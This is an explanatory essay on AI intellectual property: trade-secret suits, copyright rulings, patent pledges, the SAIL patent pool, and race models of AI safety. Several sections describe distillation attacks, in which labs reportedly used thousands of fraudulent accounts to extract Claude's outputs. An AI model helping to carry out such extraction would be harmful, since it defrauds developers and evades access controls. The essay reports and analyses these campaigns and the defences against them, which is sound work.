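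In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying confidential files about its Grok models before taking a job at OpenAI. A federal judge, Rita Lin, temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. In September xAI sued OpenAI too, alleging that it had recruited xAI staff to get source code and know-how about building data centers. Lin dismissed that complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it, because it mainly alleged misconduct by the departing employees and little by OpenAI itself.

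In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade secret theft. He had copied more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and supercomputers while he was setting up a company in China.

No developer appears to have withdrawn a model because of a case like these. These cases mostly restrain individuals and make companies more careful about what new recruits bring with them. They don't stop engineers from using what they remember in general terms.

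Trade secret law reaches further abroad than patent law. Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, hired engineers from Motorola Solutions in Malaysia who brought thousands of confidential documents with them. In 2024 an appeals court in Chicago let Motorola recover money for Hytera's sales around the world, because Hytera had promoted the radios at American trade shows. Earlier that year a trial judge had ordered Hytera to stop selling radios everywhere after it defied an order about a related case in China, but the appeals court suspended the ban within weeks. A patent owner could not have obtained either order with American patents alone. But the appeals court ruled seven years after Motorola sued, and Hytera, like SMIC before it, stayed in business.

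### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation trains a model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions, so it can be done without stealing any documents. Developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the method widely used and legitimate. But the terms of use of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid training a competing model on their models' outputs.

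Those terms have weak legal backing. A laboratory that works through false identities or resellers is hard to trace and harder to sue, especially in China. Copyright probably doesn't help, because American courts require a human author and a chatbot's answers don't have one. Trade secret law is also a poor fit, because the developer shows the answers to its customers.

The most helpful precedent for developers is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which competitors used a bot to collect millions of life insurance quotes from a public website. An appeals court held that taking so many quotes could amount to stealing the secret database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A developer could argue that collecting millions of a model's answers is similar. The company that trained on those answers would reply that it built a different model that behaves somewhat like the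 original.

American developers have accused Chinese laboratories but don't appear to have tested the argument against one in court. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes a June letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest such campaign it knew of. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* collects the figures that Anthropic published for several laboratories in September. The figures cover different periods, so the last column converts them to daily averages.

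| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

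These numbers come from the accuser, and they measure the amount of traffic, not how useful it was. EconoTimes points out that the disclosures don't show how much of China's progress came from distillation. An exchange can be one short question or a long programming session, and some of the accounts may have served ordinary Chinese users who can't buy Claude directly.

### What governments did about it

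Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes an April 2026 memorandum in which the White House science office said that foreign entities were copying American models through distillation. On July 22, the office's director, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build its new open-weight model, Kimi K3. Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios gave no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into Kimi K3. The two models came out so close together that researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot would have had time to use Fable's outputs.

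In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency went further and issued a joint advisory. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI and dated the copying back to late 2024 (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

Congress has moved more slowly. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee approved in April, would require the government to publish a list of the companies responsible and would authorize sanctions against them. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that running it would cost $35 million through 2031. The act had not passed by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to adopt it and the Commerce Department to blacklist the laboratories involved.

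A second House bill, from October, would only ask the government's standards institute for voluntary guidance on preventing distillation. Representative Pat Harrigan, one of its sponsors, told CyberScoop that China may prefer to stay six to 12 months behind at 5% to 10% of the American cost, then overtake when American investment falters (*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models trail by seven months on average falls within his range, but the cost figure is his own.

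On November 24, the Commerce Department blacklisted a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba and six companies linked to the data center firm Megaspeed. It cited the risk that they would pass restricted chips to China, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The sanctions Washington has actually imposed therefore rest on existing chip controls, not on a new rule about distillation.

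### The case for leaving distillation alone

China's government rejects the accusations. Days after the White House statement, it accused American companies of training on Chinese examples and called the threat of sanctions baseless (*China accuses US AI firms of using its data*, The Straits Times, 2026). Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the state newspaper Global Times that distillation is a standard compression technique and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder". Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, report his view without any opposing one. Outside China, CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (2026) made a similar point, noting that ownership of the data in AI systems is disputed because American developers trained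 on other people's work without asking.

Developers of open-weight models also have a practical reason to worry about broad rules. DeepSeek released R1 under a license that expressly allows others to distill it, and Meta changed its Llama license in 2024 to let users improve other models with Llama's outputs. Much open research depends on such permission. A law that treated all training on another model's outputs as theft would cover even training that the model's owner allows. Under the October bill, the standards institute would have to separate permitted training from prohibited training, so its first job would be to define an attack.

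The charge of hypocrisy has some merit when it comes to who owns the data, but it doesn't excuse fake accounts. Unlike a company that publishes its weights, one that sells access under terms forbidding copying has not agreed to be copied. A narrow rule against fraudulent access would cover most of what Anthropic has complained about without restricting open-weight developers.

### Whether the lag has grown

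Technical defenses have probably done more than the law to limit distillation. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that distillers collected 90% to 99% less data after Anthropic restricted access to Claude's reasoning. Anthropic can count only the distillers it recognizes, so the true reduction may be smaller.

Even a cut of that size might leave enough data for distillation. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens. A 90% cut would leave 10 billion, more than twice what distilling R1 requires, while a 99% cut would leave 1 billion, which is too few. Newer and larger models probably need more data than R1 did, so the safeguards may hinder distillation more than this comparison suggests.

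*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) gives the best evidence of an actual delay. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. One unnamed person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, and said the new limits on rented American chips could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power.

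Insiders may find it convenient to blame American measures for delays with other causes. Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, the same week, and says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three times its size. If so, the company has found a way around part of the problem.

A longer interval between releases would widen the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. If a follower's models are two months behind the closed frontier at release and it releases one every six months, it is five months behind on average, because the lag grows by a day each day until the next release. With a year between models, the average rises to eight months. Releases from other open-weight developers would partly make up for the delay, unless the same measures slowed them too.

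None of this was visible in the measured lag by early December. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out three weeks after Anthropic announced its safeguards and trailed by about as much as the best earlier releases had. Moonshot had probably gathered most of its training data before the announcement, so the next generation of models will be the first real test. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the combined chip and distillation limits as a sudden crisis for Chinese developers. If it is right, the lag should grow noticeably during 2027, but it will be hard to tell how much each limit contributed.

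### Copyright in the training data

Copyright works differently because the people enforcing it are mostly authors, publishers and artists, who want payment from every developer and have no stake in which one leads. In most American cases, the court must decide whether copying a work to train a model is fair use, an exception for copying that is reasonable given its purpose and its effect on the market for the original.

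In June 2025 two judges in San Francisco's federal court ruled, days apart, on whether training AI models on copyrighted books is fair use. William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train Claude on books it had bought and scanned, but that downloading more than seven million pirated copies to build a permanent library was not fair use. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but only because the authors suing it had brought too little evidence of harm. He thought that training without permission would often be illegal, since a model can flood the market with competing works. Alsup had rejected that theory, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce competing works.

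That September, Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each deliberately copied work, so a jury could in theory have awarded up to $72 billion. The settlement covers only past conduct and gives Anthropic no license for future use.

A careful developer could comply with the ruling for far less than the settlement. Alsup objected to how Anthropic got the books, which it could have bought instead. If a copy cost $20 to buy and scan, all 480,000 would cost less than $10 million. The cost would be far higher if appeals courts adopted Chhabria's view, because developers would then need the authors' permission as well as a copy of each book.

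The case most like distillation went against the developer. Ross Intelligence, a small company, trained a legal search engine on summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, after Thomson Reuters had refused it a license. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that this was not fair use, largely because Ross wanted to compete with Westlaw. Ross appealed, though it had already closed in early 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. Unlike the model outputs used in distillation, Westlaw's summaries were written by people, which gave Thomson Reuters a copyright to enforce.

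Courts in Germany and England disagree about whether a trained model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics of nine German songs and so contained unlawful copies. A week earlier the High Court in London had decided that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its parameters don't store the pictures it was trained on. The disagreement matters most for open-weight models, because under the Munich court's reasoning anyone in Germany who hosts a model that has memorized protected text may be distributing copies of that text, and a German court could order the host to take the model down.

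Some developers have chosen to license copyrighted text. News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, agreed in 2024 to license its articles to OpenAI for a reported $250 million over five years. Publishers can sell the same archive to several developers, so these deals mainly raise the cost of building a model rather than prevent anyone from building one. A follower that distills a model trained on licensed articles gets part of their value without paying the publisher, so copyright owners also have a reason to oppose distillation.

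## Whether enforcement entrenches the leading AI firms

Legal costs hurt small developers more than large ones. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case and kept operating, while Ross Intelligence shut down four years before a court ruled on the copyright case against it. Some critics of patent enforcement expect a more lasting effect, in which companies with large patent portfolios license each other cheaply, as chipmakers did, while newcomers with nothing to trade have to pay full price or stay out. Enforcement would then protect the leaders even from rivals with better technology.

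### Outbidding a newcomer

The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 why an established firm might patent an invention it does not intend to use. Suppose a company earns 100 as the only seller of a product. If a newcomer patented a substitute, the two would compete and earn 40 each. The newcomer would spend up to 40 to win that patent. The incumbent would spend up to 60, because it keeps 100 if it wins and earns only 40 if it loses. The incumbent can therefore outspend the newcomer even if it is worse at research, and then leave the substitute unused.

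*Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) points out that the model assumes the bigger spender is almost certain to win the patent, the patent is the only way into the market, and the incumbent has no other competitors. The model also assumes that the newcomer can't sell the patent.

Salant (1982) challenged that last assumption in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*. If a newcomer won the patent, the two firms would earn 80 between them as competitors, but 100 if one bought the other out. If they split the extra 20 evenly, each would end up with 50. Winning the patent is then worth 50 to the newcomer and 50 to the incumbent, which would keep 100 instead of 50. The two stakes are equal however the firms divide the 20, so the firm that is better at research wins. This helps inventors more than customers, since one company still ends up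 with the whole market unless competition authorities block the sale.

The incumbent also loses its advantage if the invention makes the old product worthless. Suppose the incumbent earns 100 from the old product, and the new one would earn 150 for whichever firm patents it and leave the other with nothing. In an auction for the patent, both would bid up to 150. But research spending only improves the odds of a discovery, and Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that the incumbent then tends to invest less than the newcomer. As long as no rival is close to succeeding, a discovery would add only 50 to the incumbent's earnings, while a newcomer would gain the full 150.

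Frontier AI looks more like these exceptions than like the original model. Several companies already compete, so one that bought a patent to keep out a newcomer would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its rivals. A new AI model can also make last year's nearly worthless. Google's patents on self-attention come closest to covering the only way into the market, but Google has let competitors use the method for years.

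Ceccagnoli (2009), in *Appropriability, Preemption, and Firm Performance*, tested the theory on 330 publicly traded American manufacturers, using a survey of research managers covering 1991 to 1993. About a third of the firms had applied for a recent patent to stop rivals from patenting something related, with no plan to license or trade it. The practice raised the value that investors put on a firm's research. The effect was largest for firms that had a large market share and faced competing research, and smaller in industries with frequent breakthroughs, including computers and electronic components. Because share prices reflect investors' expectations, the study doesn't measure how many newcomers the patents kept out.

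### The truce among large patent owners

No leading AI developer appears to have sued another over patents on its models. The threat of a countersuit is much of the reason, and it deters the biggest sellers most. For example, if one developer sells $50 billion a year, another sells $5 billion, and each could win a 3% royalty on the other's sales, the larger company would owe $1.5 billion a year and the smaller one $150 million, so the larger company does better by not suing.

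By the same reasoning, the truce is most at risk from a company with many patents and few AI sales, or from a former leader. Texas Instruments sued its Japanese licensees when they were overtaking American chipmakers, and Nokia sued Apple when the iPhone was taking its customers. IBM has the patents for a similar campaign, and in 2018 it won about $83 million in a suit against the shopping site Groupon over patents on basic web technology.

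Open-source licensing also helps discourage patent suits. Much AI software is released under the Apache 2.0 license, which gives every user a license to the contributors' patents that the code relies on and ends that license for anyone who files a patent suit over the code. Google released its original transformer code on those terms in 2017. The license doesn't cover rivals that wrote their own versions, but Google would look inconsistent if it sued them.

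Competitors now share more of this software formally. SiliconANGLE's *Linux Foundation announces Agentic AI Foundation joined by Anthropic, OpenAI, Block* (2025) reports that the three companies gave some of their tools to a new nonprofit, including Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to other software. Google, Microsoft and Amazon joined as well. Nvidia will release its future Nemotron open models under a permissive Linux Foundation license that includes intellectual property protections.

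Sharing is easiest where everyone gains from compatible software, but developers are less willing to share the models they sell. Google and OpenAI both signed the July letter supporting open-weight AI, as Axios reported, yet they offer mostly closed models.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI has gone further than its rivals by publicly pledging "to only use our patents defensively". It made the pledge in a short statement in October 2024, which now appears as OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025). The pledge doesn't protect anyone who threatens or sues OpenAI, helps someone else to do so, or engages in "activities that harm us or our users".

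That last exception could cover almost any competitor. *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024), by patent lawyers at MBHB, argues that taking OpenAI's customers, or even criticizing the company, might count as harm. It also argues that a statement on a website doesn't bind OpenAI as a contract would, that OpenAI can withdraw it at any time, and that a buyer of the patents probably wouldn't have to honor it.

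Courts have little experience with promises not to enforce patents. According to the academic article *OpenAI's Patent Pledge*, the first ruling on one was the English High Court's decision in *Moderna v Pfizer/BioNTech*. Moderna promised in 2020 not to enforce its Covid-19 patents during the pandemic, then narrowed the promise in March 2022. The court held that its rivals could not rely on the original promise after that date. By that reasoning, OpenAI's pledge might protect a developer for what it did while the pledge was in force, but not for long afterwards.

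OpenAI gave up little by making the pledge, since it had only 11 US patents at the time. But IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) found that some had taken only nine or ten months from application to grant, in exchange for extra fees and a shorter term. The blog suggested that OpenAI wanted patents either to enforce or to bargain with. A company that expects to be sued would want them for the same reasons, and lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024) thought OpenAI might be preparing for suits by competitors and patent-assertion companies.

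The law professor Shubha Ghosh observed in Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI's Recent Patent Pledge* that OpenAI can still enforce its copyrights, trade secrets and terms of service despite the pledge. For a developer that wants to train on ChatGPT's answers, the terms of service are the bigger obstacle.

None of this restrains a non-practicing entity, which has no products to countersue over and no standing among open-source programmers to lose.

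### The Shared AI License Foundation

In April 2026 a group of companies launched the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL) to turn the informal truce into a contract. SAIL (2026) warned that some AI patents would "inevitably" reach owners who exist to enforce them. Its founders are Anthropic, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and the biotechnology company Genentech. The payments company Block and the design software company Figma joined at the launch, and eBay and TD Bank took observer seats on the board.

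Each member licenses the others to use its patents on foundation models, which are large models adaptable to many tasks, and on supporting software, including training software. The license is worldwide and royalty-free, according to CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026), but members can't transfer it or pass it on to others. Membership costs $25,000 a year, with discounts for smaller companies.

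Scherer (2026) reports in *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* that the agreement excludes hardware, user applications, user interfaces and models built for a single field. Genentech could therefore still sue another member over AI that designs drugs.

SAIL helps with patents that members sell later, because in the United States the buyer of a patent generally has to respect existing licenses. If IBM sold a training patent to a litigation company, that company could sue OpenAI over it but not Anthropic. This makes SAIL much more durable than OpenAI's pledge, though it offers no protection from patents that outsiders already own.

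SAIL's members have filed or acquired more than 33,000 patent families since 2019, but that figure seems to include inventions of every kind. Scherer used data from LexisNexis, a sister company of his publisher, to estimate what the agreement covers.

| Member | Share of SAIL's qualifying patents | Share of the member's own portfolio that qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 60.2% | 4.3% |
| Microsoft | 31.7% | 3% |
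| Meta | At most 7.8% | 1.7% |
| Anthropic | 0.3% | 41.2% |

If 3% to 4.3% of the 33,000 patent families qualify, SAIL's members share about 1,000 to 1,400 of them. The true number may be higher because the percentages describe whole portfolios, and recent patents are more likely to concern AI. Block, Figma and Genentech add almost none, so SAIL mainly lets the other members license patents from IBM and Microsoft.

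OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and xAI were absent from the launch. Google's absence matters most because of its transformer patents. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Scherer that several top firms want proprietary tools to preserve their lead. Google also has a commercial reason to stay out, since joining would give Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft free use of its most valuable AI patents in return for less valuable ones.

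SAIL was still looking for members at the end of May (Scherer, 2026), and by early December it did not appear to have announced any new ones. The Agentic AI Foundation, the nonprofit that Anthropic, OpenAI and Block started in December 2025, grew to 305 members in less than a year (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). A Gold membership there costs $200,000, eight times SAIL's fee, so price probably isn't what keeps companies out of SAIL. A company that joins a standards body gains influence over software it already uses, whereas joining SAIL means giving away patent rights to avoid lawsuits that, for most companies, nobody has yet filed.

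SAIL's manager, Linda Biel, told Scherer that SAIL had not ruled out Chinese developers but didn't want to admit companies with a history of disregarding intellectual property. SAIL's rules also exclude anyone on certain US government restriction lists, which probably shuts out Z.AI, since the Commerce Department blacklisted it in January 2025. Yehua Zhang, a technology lawyer who practices in China, has proposed that the Chinese government set up a similar pool of its own. Having two such pools would make it easier for companies to operate in their home markets but would not reduce their patent risk abroad.

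### A cheap way in, or a club

SAIL looks like a bargain for a start-up with few patents. Anthropic supplies 0.3% of the qualifying patents and may use all of them. By comparison, a new chip manufacturer in the 1990s expected to spend $100 million or more on licenses. SAIL's fee is also small relative to what a start-up spends on training large models. International Business Times UK's *Another AI Firm Is Paying SpaceX $6.3B for Nvidia Compute* (2026) reports that Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, will pay $150 million a month for computing power. SAIL's annual fee equals about seven minutes of that spending.

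The arrangement is less attractive to a start-up whose main asset is an invention. If a small company patented a much cheaper way to train models, it could stay outside SAIL and charge Microsoft and Meta for a license, or use the patent to win a partnership. As a member, it would have to let them use the method for free, and they could profit from it more because they have far more customers and computing power. The agreement therefore favors the companies that are strongest in other respects, which in AI are the largest ones.

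The five founders also fill the board. Marks & Clerk's *SAIL Foundation* predicts questions about how the group is governed and whether it will have to license on fair and non-discriminatory terms, as owners of essential phone patents usually promise to do. So far, SAIL has published its terms and offers them to almost anyone.

SAIL doesn't give its members any new patents to sue with, though critics could reasonably worry about the companies left outside. IBM, for example, could have sued a newcomer before April 2026 and still can. An outsider is worse off only relative to competitors that have joined, and that disadvantage grows with the membership. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, expects that membership could "snowball" for this reason.

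The precedent is the Open Invention Network, which IBM, Red Hat, Sony and others founded in 2005 to protect Linux, the free operating system. Members agree not to assert their patents against Linux and related software, and the network bought patents to deter others from doing so. Membership was free for about two decades, and thousands joined. Microsoft, which claimed in 2007 that Linux and other free software infringed 235 of its patents, joined in 2018.

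The network didn't shut out small companies, which is good evidence for the more favorable reading of SAIL. But it took 13 years to recruit Microsoft, the patent owner that worried Linux users most. By then Linux already ran Android phones and much of the world's cloud computing, so the lack of a license hadn't stopped it from spreading. The network's members also share Linux and make their money from other things, whereas Anthropic sells foundation models, so members of SAIL have much more to lose by helping a newcomer.

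### Fewer firms with more of the patents

The economists Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates argue that established American companies have become harder to catch. Since about 1980, industries have become more concentrated, profit margins have risen, and new firms have made up a shrinking share of businesses. *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?* (2023), their paper on these trends, uses a model to investigate why.

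In Akcigit and Ates's model, a leader and a follower compete in each industry. The follower can catch up through its own research, by imitating the leader, or when the leader's patent expires. When knowledge spreads less through imitation and patent expiry, leaders move further ahead and can charge more. Followers then see less chance of catching up and spend less on research, and fewer new firms enter. Akcigit and Ates compared this explanation with lower corporate taxes, larger research subsidies and higher entry costs, and found that slower diffusion of knowledge accounted for the largest part of these changes.

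The 1% of firms with the largest patent holdings received about 35% of new patents in the early 1980s and almost half by the 2010s. The largest firms' share of patent purchases also rose from about 30% to about 55%, while newcomers' share of new patents fell. Ownership of American AI patents became similarly concentrated.

This evidence fits the claim that leading firms use patents to keep others behind, but it doesn't prove it. Akcigit and Ates inferred that knowledge was spreading more slowly because this best explained the other trends, but they didn't observe it directly. Slower diffusion might play a smaller role in a model that included other causes, such as the growing advantage of owning large amounts of data. Large firms could also hold more patents simply because they do more of the research.

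Frontier AI also differs from the economy they describe, because knowledge about AI models spreads quickly even though AI patents are concentrated. Open-weight developers have stayed about three months behind the best public models for at least a year, and new companies such as DeepSeek have reached the group just behind the leaders.

### What keeps newcomers out now

Money and computing power already determine who can train a frontier model. S&P Global (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a $110 billion funding round, including $50 billion from Amazon, of which $35 billion is conditional. A newcomer would need extraordinary backing to raise that much, with or without patents.

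By a rough comparison, patent fees would add little to an AI developer's costs. Phone makers that had no patents to trade paid perhaps 4.6% of their sales in royalties. At that rate, an AI developer with $1 billion in revenue would owe $46 million a year, or about nine days of Reflection AI's computing bill. An injunction would do far more damage, but American courts rarely grant one to a patent owner that only wants to license.

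Patents could still entrench the leaders indirectly, by making it more expensive for new developers to raise money. Investors who put billions into a new developer will ask whether Google could sue it. Start-ups in heavily patented software markets got their first funding later than others. That concern may explain some of Anthropic's interest in SAIL, since Anthropic had few patents and was raising very large sums. But the risk of lawsuits hasn't visibly deterred investors from backing AI companies.

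The effect is probably larger on companies that never try to train a frontier model. A start-up that adapts an open-weight model for hospitals may need only a few million dollars to start, and defending one patent suit through trial can cost as much. SAIL wouldn't help it much, because the agreement excludes applications and models built for a single field. The *Recentive* decision against generic uses of machine learning could help more, if the start-up can afford to litigate until a ruling.

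## Whether enforcement intensifies the race between AI developers

Even if enforcement keeps few newcomers out, it could change how hard existing developers compete. They can race for patents, which give the first to file a legal right to stop the others, or for capabilities, where the first to build a stronger model gets customers and publicity but rivals may still build the same thing.

AI developers can race faster for patents without racing faster for capabilities. American chipmakers, for example, doubled their patents per dollar of research in the decade to 1992, mostly by filing on inventions they already had. Enforcement intensifies the race for capabilities only if it changes what the winner gets, how many developers compete, or how closely they follow one another.

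### What patent-race theory predicts

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modeled identical firms that each pay for research up front. Spending more makes an early discovery more likely but not certain, and the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. In this model, a more valuable prize makes every firm spend more. Extra rivals make each firm spend less, because each is less likely to win, but the invention still arrives sooner because more firms are searching.

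Suppose an invention is worth 100, firms discount future income at 10% a year, and a firm that spends x makes the discovery at a rate of 0.1√x per year. Two firms would spend about 12 each and could expect a discovery after 17 months. Five would spend about 8 each and could expect one eight months sooner, but total spending would rise from about 25 to about 38. Loury concluded that too many firms enter and that they duplicate too much of each other's work.

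Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, similarly found that competition in research can push innovation past the socially best level. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, let firms adjust their spending during the race and considered imperfect patents, which let losers earn something by imitating the winner. In all these models, firms hurry because the winner earns more than the losers. Stricter enforcement widens that gap, which is the main reason to expect it to intensify a race.

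The sequencing of the human genome fits the theory. In 1998 Celera announced that it would finish within three years, and it planned to patent some genes and sell access to its data. The public project had been aiming for 2005. Within months it moved its target to 2003 and added an earlier rough draft. Both sides presented drafts in June 2000, and the public scientists then needed almost three more years to fill most of the gaps. They had sped up because they feared private ownership and also wanted the credit.

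### A bigger prize against fewer rivals

Enforcement could also drive some rivals out, which would reduce total effort. A simple contest shows how the two effects compare. Suppose n equal developers compete for a prize V, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. A developer that spends x while the others together spend X expects to earn Vx/(x + X) − x, which is highest when VX/(x + X)² = 1. All n developers spend the same amount, so X = (n − 1)x. Each therefore spends V(n − 1)/n², and total spending is V(n − 1)/n.

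With five developers and a prize of 100, the total is 80. If enforcement leaves only three developers, the total falls to 67 if the prize stays at 100, and exceeds 80 only if the prize rises above 120. These numbers, like the others in the table, are illustrative.

| Developers left | Spending by each (prize of 100) | Total spending (prize of 100) | Prize that brings the total back to 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
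| 5 | 16 | 80 | 100 |
| 4 | 19 | 75 | 107 |
| 3 | 22 | 67 | 120 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 160 |

However, the date when somebody reaches a dangerous capability may depend less on total spending than on what each of the largest developers spends, because one company trains each frontier model on its own computing budget. In this contest, the remaining developers each spend more whenever a rival leaves, even if the prize stays the same.

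Enforcement may also shrink the prize, because the developer with the best model may owe royalties to someone else, whereas the winner of a patent race owns the patent. If patent owners outside the race took 5 of the 100, the five developers would compete for 95 and spend 76 in total. Google could collect on its transformer patents whichever rival was ahead, so enforcing them would give it little new reason to hurry.

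### Cutting corners on safety

Developers can also compete by taking fewer safety precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can improve its chance of winning by choosing a lower s. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

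A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 0 they don't care who wins, and at e = 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. Staying behind gives it s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays only if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can raise its safety to Δ/e, but no higher, without being overtaken. If its lead halves, it will halve its safety level.

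The table applies the paper's formulas to a case where µ is 2. The percentages show how the model behaves and are not forecasts.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

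Danger rises with the teams' enmity, and in most cases with their number and with what they know about each other. Extra teams can make the race slightly safer when skill matters much more than skimping on safety and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks. With µ, the importance of skill relative to skimping, at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five.

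If enforcement cut the field from five teams to three and changed nothing else, the risk in the last column would fall from 45% to 32% at an enmity of 0.5. But exclusive rights also make losing worse, which has the same effect in the model as greater enmity. If enmity rose to 1, the risk with three teams would be 53%, higher than the original 45%.

Patents can also reduce what a developer loses by falling behind. Nokia lost the smartphone race and still collected royalties from Apple. An AI developer that expected similar income after losing would have less reason to take risks to win. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the Armstrong model to study a more direct version of this idea, in which developers promise in advance to share extremely large profits.

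Published patents probably add little to the danger that arises when teams know more about each other. A patent application describes a method but doesn't show how capable its owner's next model will be, and developers learn more about that from tests of each other's released models. A published method could still help a trailing team catch up and so shrink the leader's advantage. But applications are usually published 18 months after filing, and by then most of the methods that gave the leader its advantage will probably have spread or gone out of date.

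### Models that revise these results

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with even the smallest lead always wins. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a draft that they later revised for publication, allows for luck. Teams that learn they are far apart compete less, while teams that learn they are close cut corners. When a small lead almost guarantees victory, the second effect is stronger and public information is more dangerous, as in the original model. In a less decisive race, the first effect is stronger and it is safer for every team to know where the others stand. The draft also lets losing teams cause disasters, which makes the race more dangerous because weak teams take more risks and every team relies on the others to be careful.

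The claim that more competitors mean more danger has held up better. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources toward speed. Firms may race even when they expect the result to be bad for them, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. According to UChicago Harris (2026), giving firms more resources can improve safety when there are few firms. By the same logic, large legal bills in a concentrated industry could slow development and still make it more dangerous, because the firms would have less to spend on safety.

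*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) tries to quantify the race between AI developers. In its model, a catastrophe at one of three labs ruins all of them, so each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds. An earlier model, *To regulate or not* (2019), assumed instead that developers who skip safety steps bear the risk themselves. Gan's labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. In the model, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts. Under a common speed limit chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they would take 69 months.

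Those figures depend on a pessimistic scenario in which racing at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, whereas surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%. The comparisons between cases are more useful than the absolute numbers. With two labs, the same progress takes 28 months and the risk falls to 53%, while with four or five it takes 15 months and the risk rises to 81%.

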